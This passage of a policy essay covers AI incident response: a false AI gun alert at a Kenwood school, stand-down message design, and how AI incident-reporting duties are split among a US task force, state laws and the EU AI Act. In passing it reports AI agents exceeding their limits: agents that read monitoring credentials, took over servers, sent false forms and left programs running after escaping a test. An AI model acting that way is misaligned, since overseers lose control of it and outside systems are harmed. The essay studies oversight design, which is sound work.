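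Investigators could not confirm that administrators had received in-person training, because nobody produced attendance records. They recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. They found no bias in the system, a conclusion the student's grandfather disputes. They also found that the student's hand movement and position had set off the alert, whereas a company spokesperson had cited the lighting on the packet.

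The account of what police did comes largely from a lawsuit that four students filed on 17 November 2026 (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). They allege that at least six cars and eight officers came, that several officers had their guns drawn, and that police handcuffed and searched all four students. They also allege that the responding officers had not seen the cancellation (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). No court has ruled on these claims.

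The students also allege that more than 99% of the system's alerts in the county were false. Matthews (2026) points out in *What is Omnilalert?* that the inspector general's finding was narrower. Omnilert's staff dismissed 96% of what the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they passed on required a call to police. Some of the other alerts they passed on involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a look. According to the lawsuit, the software estimated a 90% probability that it had detected a gun. Even if that is right, the record of earlier alerts was a much better guide to whether police should come.

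The principal's call also made an old alert look like new evidence. The principal had seen the same images as the reviewers, but the officers were sent to deal with a suspicious person with a weapon. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* reports that the principal's message described the object as "maybe not" a gun. The description of the call that officers answered does not include this doubt.

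### A stand-down message that keeps up with the alert

The cancellation went to Omnilert's list of recipients, but people who were not on the list had also heard about the alert by phone. A stand-down message, which cancels an earlier alert, has to reach everyone who received that alert. Each alert therefore needs a number that people pass on with it, even by voice, and anyone who forwards the alert should record who received it. Before sending officers, a dispatcher would ask for the number and look up the alert's status. At Kenwood, a dispatcher who did so at 7.17 would have learned that reviewers had cancelled the alert 11 minutes earlier.

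Recipients should also have to acknowledge the cancellation message. Suppose each of 15 people has a 95% chance of noticing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Reducing the list to five people lowers that to 23%. If the system instead phones everyone who hasn't acknowledged the message, and reaches 90% of them in time, the chance that at least one of the 15 misses the cancellation falls to about 7%. The system should also update the original alert so that anyone who opens the picture sees a notice across it that reviewers have cancelled the alert.

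A stand-down message should state who checked the alert, what evidence they used and which steps to reverse. The Pacific Command's plane took off after an all-clear because the conference had already started its preparations, and a general announcement that there was no threat did not stop them. The message also needs its own format, so that nobody has to call a higher alert to end one.

A cancellation should apply only to one alert and any others that rest on the same evidence. If a teacher sees a gun in person, that is a new observation with a new number. The earlier cancellation must not delay it, because reviewers can be wrong and automated systems miss real weapons. A student wounded in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to detect the gun.

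A forged cancellation would be very useful to an intruder. Suppose that staff cancel half of all false alerts and that attackers forge a cancellation for 10% of real ones. If a single alert has a 0.9% chance of being right, a cancellation lowers that chance to about 0.2%, which is low enough to accept. If two independent monitors agree, the chance of a real attack is still about 14% after a cancellation. Serious alerts therefore need a cancellation that is harder to forge. If better safeguards cut the attackers' success rate from 10% to 1%, the 14% falls to about 1.6%.

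Digital signatures provide most of that protection if the signing keys are kept off the network under investigation. OpenAI's agents read the credentials for the company's own monitoring sensors, and an intruder with similar access might have signed a cancellation. For serious alerts, one valid signature could freeze the response at its current level for ten minutes, and only a second, from another organisation, could lower it. The second signer would call the first on a number both had recorded beforehand. The same key could not extend the freeze, so a thief with one key would gain only ten minutes, during which existing blocks would stay in place. A second signature need not take long, since officials from the schools and the police at Kenwood had both reviewed the alert within two minutes.

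## Dividing authority among AI oversight bodies

Requiring a second organisation to approve a cancellation is useful only if everyone knows beforehand which organisation can do so. Nobody has drawn up a list of who can approve cancellations in AI incidents. By January 2027, a developer whose model breaks into another company's systems may have to report to a White House task force, three American states and the European Union. These authorities define an incident differently, set different deadlines and don't answer to one another.

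### Who has to be told

The newest American duty to disclose AI incidents rests on a press statement. In October 2026, after Anthropic's models had sent false forms to real government websites, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". President Trump had set up this task force days earlier. Its leaders called disclosure "not optional", but Curi and colleagues noted that the leaders named no penalty for companies that failed to disclose. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

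| Duty | In force from | What triggers a report | Deadline and recipient | Powers behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force statement | October 2026 | Any incident involving a company's models, with no definition | Immediately, to the task force | No stated penalty |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Stolen model weights or loss of control that leads to actual harm; a catastrophe; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls and so raises the risk of one | 15 days, to the state's emergency office; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
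| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, to the state | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026 in the original law; later under a postponement | Death, serious harm, disrupted infrastructure or breached fundamental rights involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure; to a national authority | The authority must act within seven days of the report |
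| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | A serious incident | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Since August 2026, fines and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) sets out New York's terms. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

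The two European duties take effect at different times. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 has little to apply to until those rules take effect, but the duties on the most powerful general-purpose models already apply. A voluntary code of practice defines "without undue delay" for these models as two to 15 days, with a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach.

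One authority may therefore require an immediate report of an event that another does not require companies to report at all. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that state reporting laws arguably did not cover the Hugging Face breach, and that these laws require very little information where they apply. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Under the task force's October wording, OpenAI would have had to report the same breach immediately.

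A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would close part of this gap. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes four triggers for a federal report within 72 hours, three of which require no harm. One is losing control of a model. The trigger for deception is narrower than that description suggests, because the bill also requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

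The task force has begun to turn its demand into a procedure. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of a system for early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the meeting also started a period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling the government's approach. The participants discussed no new laws or rules.

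In a memo dated 7 December, the administration asked agencies to spend 12 months encouraging voluntary reports from companies and to propose ways of reducing the legal risk of making them, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported. A federal promise to reduce legal risk probably wouldn't bind a state attorney general, who could sue over the same event.

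### One event, several inquiries

Parallel inquiries have already happened. The Hugging Face breach led to a complaint to law enforcement, demands from several attorneys general and a private lawsuit. On three successive days in October, Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police, the State Department and the task force of its models' unintended actions. Each of the three had its own reason to ask questions, and the task force also told Anthropic to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement.

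No public evidence shows that these inquiries obstructed one another, or that one body mistook another's questions for a new threat. Such problems remain an expectation, but the rules could plausibly cause them. The task force wants "swift, decisive action" to repair any harm, while Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. An engineer who wipes and rebuilds a compromised machine within the hour may satisfy the task force but destroy evidence that Article 73 is meant to preserve. Copying the machine first would usually satisfy both, if someone thinks to do it.

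Separate inquiries can also make an event look larger than it is. If four attorneys general write to a developer about one breach, a fifth may count the letters as four independent concerns. The uranium claim came to seem more credible in much the same way.

### Would higher thresholds help?

Raising the threshold for a report would reduce the number of inquiries. The best argument against this comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, who asked whether the criteria in current rules catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They first wrote their own set of eight criteria, drawing on rules from public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. An assessor applies them in order:

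1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, as some do for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, whether or not anyone has been harmed.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
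5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Did permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The result is one of three decisions. "Escalate" calls for international coordination, "alert" for sharing information, and "discard" for no international response.

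Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, asking at each step what evidence was available at the time, and varied the facts to see when the result would change. Five incidents qualified for escalation, including a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. Two qualified for an alert, including an exposed database from which researchers had obtained 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes, without any known serious harm. The other three were discarded: a military targeting system, a suspected ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, and OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge user.

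The last of these cases failed the first criterion because the assessors judged that ChatGPT had not caused the shooting, although OpenAI's software had picked up a warning. Discarding the case meant only that it needed no international response, and Canadian police could still have used the information. But any scheme that first screens for harm caused by AI will overlook cases where an AI company only detected warning signs.

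Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with existing law and found four ways in which current rules miss incidents. Many rules apply only once harm is confirmed, but a developer may see a model's weights being stolen and never learn what the thief did with them. Others apply to each incident separately. No single image from the chatbot Grok would have counted as a catastrophe, but at its peak its image generator was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour.

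Some thresholds are also hard to apply. A developer can't readily measure an "infringement" of fundamental rights in its logs. California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, are clear but so high that a breach causing real harm to 10,000 users would fall below them. All the rules are also written for events with a beginning and an end, so they can't easily deal with continuing harm, such as chatbots worsening the delusions of a small share of their users. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such harm for abnormal changes in its rate, as banks do with fraud.

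These findings need some caution because all ten cases came from lists of incidents. With no harmless events included, the exercise could reveal missed cases but not false alarms, so a rule that escalated everything would have missed nothing. The results also depended on the assessors' judgement. Neither the Grok case nor the case of psychological harm reached the written scale's threshold for escalation in any single category, and both qualified only when the assessors considered the pattern as a whole. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

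Their results are still a good reason not to raise every threshold. A system can have separate thresholds for hearing about an incident and acting on it, as the American missile warning system does. AI oversight bodies could likewise accept reports of every loss of control but require much stronger evidence before responding drastically.

The fourth criterion also requires somebody to see reports from several companies. Only someone with that access could have noticed early that the stray tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta involved the same contractor.

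### What cyber reporting has already taught

Companies hit by cyberattacks have faced overlapping reporting duties for years. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. Congress had passed a law in 2022 to bring critical industries under one system, in which companies report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. Four years later, a reportable incident still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

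The definition matters because a company can't start a 72-hour clock without knowing which events start it. Gomez and colleagues similarly concluded that agreed definitions and usable data have to come before triggers, and that a gap in either affects everything built on it.

The EU has made more progress with banks. DORA, its law on their computer systems, assesses incidents using thresholds such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or effects in two or more member states. It requires banks to group incidents that share a root cause, and a bank that reports an incident under DORA doesn't have to report it under the EU's general cybersecurity law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point through which companies could report under several laws.

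California's law similarly allows the state's emergency office to accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict. If Congress adopted a clear definition, a developer could file one report for both governments.

The United States is starting with an unfortunate split. CISA receives cyber reports from critical industries, but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that it has no place in the Super Intelligence Force, whose job includes coordinating the government's dealings with those industries. CISA did help publish voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training the day after the task force first met, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A power company attacked by an escaped model might reasonably be unsure whether to contact CISA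 or the task force.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | What it would improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A single reporting point | Companies report once, and duplicates become visible | It passes information on but decides nothing |
| A lead agency for each type of incident | Somebody can give orders | The type may be unknown for days |
| A joint assessment cell | Bodies compare raw evidence before responding | It is expensive, and its members may adopt one another's mistakes |
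| Independent bodies that share only an incident number | Nobody counts one event twice, and each body keeps its own judgement | Their responses can still collide |

A shared incident number is the simplest of these measures, and it helps oversight bodies recognize when several reports describe the same incident. In September 2023, the AI Incident Database, a public collection run largely by volunteers, held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). Anyone who treated each report as a separate incident would have overestimated the number of incidents about fivefold. However, two bodies that share an incident number can still probe each other's machines.

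A single reporting point makes it easier to notice when two reports describe the same event. It also reduces the number of contacts that people must keep up to date. Eight bodies that deal with each other directly have 28 pairs of contacts, but only eight pairs if they all deal with one centre. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes comments from several American research groups that supported a central federal database, partly because companies could find root causes by comparing incidents. Reporting should be compulsory for the most serious incidents, because Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare.

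A lead agency can act quickly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, that agency would be the Department of Homeland Security. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, it could order emergency action against an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. The power would be useful against a model that its developer couldn't or wouldn't stop.

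A serious flaw in choosing the lead agency by type of incident is that the type can be misjudged at first. For a week, the Hugging Face breach looked like a crime by unknown hackers, and then it turned out to be an American company's accident. If it had looked like a foreign state's attack, an intelligence service might have led the response based on the very belief that needed checking. Dividing authority by task avoids this problem because each agency can start work before anyone knows who was responsible. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the pursuit of whoever is behind a major cyberattack, Homeland Security leads assistance to the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

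A joint cell would most directly address the problem of each party seeing only part of an incident, because the developer, the victim and an intelligence analyst could compare what they had seen. The nearest American equivalent is a group announced in July 2026 to bring together AI developers and essential services, but Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes its purpose as sharing information on software weaknesses. Such a group could pass on a warning but might not be able to judge a live incident.

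Keeping one seat occupied day and night takes about five people, so a cell with four permanent seats would need about 20. Most incidents wouldn't justify that many people, so a small duty staff could handle the reports and call in the others when an incident crossed an agreed threshold.

The evidence favours combining these arrangements: one reporting point that gives each event a number, a lead chosen for each task, and a cell that meets only for serious incidents. Each body would keep its legal powers and could still open its own inquiry. Nobody has tried this combination on AI incidents, so the support for it comes from cyber reporting, missile warning and the failures of the past year. Authority is the hardest part to transfer because the parties may be in different countries.

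### One night under the combined arrangement

Suppose the invented test from the beginning goes wrong again, on a Friday night in March 2027. The developer is in California, the software company whose server the agent attacks is in New York, and both have joined the arrangement. Times are measured from the first alert.

| Time | What happens | Who may act alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The developer's monitor flags outgoing traffic. The engineer on call stops the test and copies the machines before changing them. | The developer, to stop its own test |
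| 0:10 | The software company sees thousands of login attempts, blocks the addresses and sends them to the reporting point, which opens incident 417. | The company, to block traffic to its own servers |
| 0:20 | The developer reports one of the same addresses. The reporting point adds it to 417 and connects the two companies' duty staff. | The reporting point, to match reports |
| 0:30 | The national cyber agency notices the machines and is about to probe them. A private check shows that they belong to 417, so an analyst phones the reporting point instead. | The agency, to keep watching traffic it can lawfully see |
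| 0:45 | The login attempts continue, because the agent left a program running on a rented machine. The cloud company isolates that machine and keeps a copy. | The cloud company, to isolate a customer's machine |
| 1:30 | The assessment cell compares both companies' logs and concludes that a test escaped. One analyst disagrees because of a connection nobody can explain. The cell sends out its conclusion and the disagreement together. | The cell, to issue an assessment |
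| 6:00 | The agency finds that the connection was its own routine probe from earlier that week and tells the cell's cleared members. The analyst withdraws the objection, and the cell sends a stand-down message to everyone who received 417. | The cell, with a second organisation's signature |
| By 72:00 | Lawyers for both companies have the same factual record. The developer files with New York if the event meets the state's definition. | Each regulator, to open its own inquiry |

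Both companies' reports have the same number, and the probe that triggered the developer's monitor in the first version of this story never happens.

The developer, the company and the cloud provider can take their first steps without permission, because those steps affect only their own systems and can be undone. Police may also act alone if someone's life is in danger. Only the lead agency for the task can decide to reach into another organisation's machines or publicly blame a state, and it must first read the assessment and any objections. The cell can't order either step. Senators Hart and Goldwater wanted the same separation in missile warning.

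If the cell has produced nothing after an hour, the lead agency decides with the evidence it has. This rule is risky when the evidence is poor, but without it, a slow meeting could delay the response to an attack.

The example was designed to go well, and its weakest assumption is that the developer realises at minute 20 that it has something to report. OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal server six days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began, but regarded this as part of a test. If OpenAI had been required to report every loss of control, its report might have been on file in time to be matched with Hugging Face's, provided that both named the same server.

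### If the centre fails, or serves somebody's interests

A reporting point can stop working, perhaps because of the attack that everyone wants to report. Suppose it is unavailable 2% of the time, or about a week a year, and direct calls between the bodies succeed 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, both routes fail only 0.4% of the time, or about a day and a half a year. The failures won't be independent if the telephone system and the reporting point run on the same company's cloud. The bodies should therefore also keep the direct phone numbers on paper and call them occasionally to check that they work.

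Capture is the more serious objection, and events in 2026 support it. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models is supposed to be independent, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that Michael, who is designing the incident reports, has also threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies, is another of the task force's leaders, so a developer that reports to this group is telling several people who could punish it.

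Companies can capture an oversight body too. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised one proposed framework for leaving key evaluation methods to be developed later with the firms being evaluated. Secrecy makes either kind of capture hard to detect. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House planned in September to keep its AI framework private, and even the companies it had consulted were relying on memory for its contents.

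American aviation deals with part of this problem by separating the collection of safety reports from punishment. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others on behalf of the aviation regulator. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't fine anyone. Dixon and Frase propose an independent investigation board for AI on similar grounds. An AI reporting point could also follow this model, with a director whom the president can't dismiss at will, although American courts may not uphold that protection.

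Protection from punishment should have limits. A developer that hides an escape for months and reports it the day before a newspaper does deserves little leniency. The protection could apply only to prompt reports and only to their contents, so prosecutors could still get the same facts from other sources.

A joint assessment can also keep the one person who is right from being heard, or make the objection easy to miss, as happened to the State Department's dissent on the uranium claim. Each member of the cell should be able to attach an objection that nobody else can edit and that is always sent with the conclusion. Any of the bodies should also remain free to warn a possible victim directly. Both rules will sometimes spread a mistaken worry, but an objection adds only a few lines of text, and whoever receives a warning can check it against the incident number.

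### Putting the arrangement to the test

Gomez and colleagues suggest exercises with several kinds of participant as the next step for their criteria. Such exercises would also suit the institutions if the organisers included harmless events as well as real incidents, because an exercise consisting only of attacks rewards people for raising the alarm every time.

The most useful exercise would give two bodies different parts of the information about one event, without telling either that the other had the rest. Observers would time how long the two took to discover that they were handling the same incident, and count any action by one that the other mistook for a new threat. A second exercise could take the reporting point offline halfway through. A third could give one junior analyst the only evidence against the group's conclusion, to see whether it reaches the person making the decision.

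Running half the exercises with the cell and half without it, in random order, would show whether the cell was worth its cost. A few successes would prove little, because even after 30 exercises without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 10%.

Real incidents would supply other measures:

- the time from the first alert at any body to the first conversation between two of them
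- the share of duplicate reports that the reporting point matched, and how often it wrongly merged separate incidents
- the number of alerts that turned out to be responses to another oversight body
- how often an objection attached to an assessment proved right

Merging reports of separate incidents by mistake deserves as much attention as failing to merge reports of the same incident. If the reporting point files a real attack under the incident number of a stray test, the stand-down message for the test could also stop the response to the attack.

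Someone also has to look for incidents that nobody reported. The companies that signed the non-binding White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on 3 December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The auditors could start by drawing a random sample of each company's internal alerts, including those its staff dismissed, and comparing it with what the company told outsiders.
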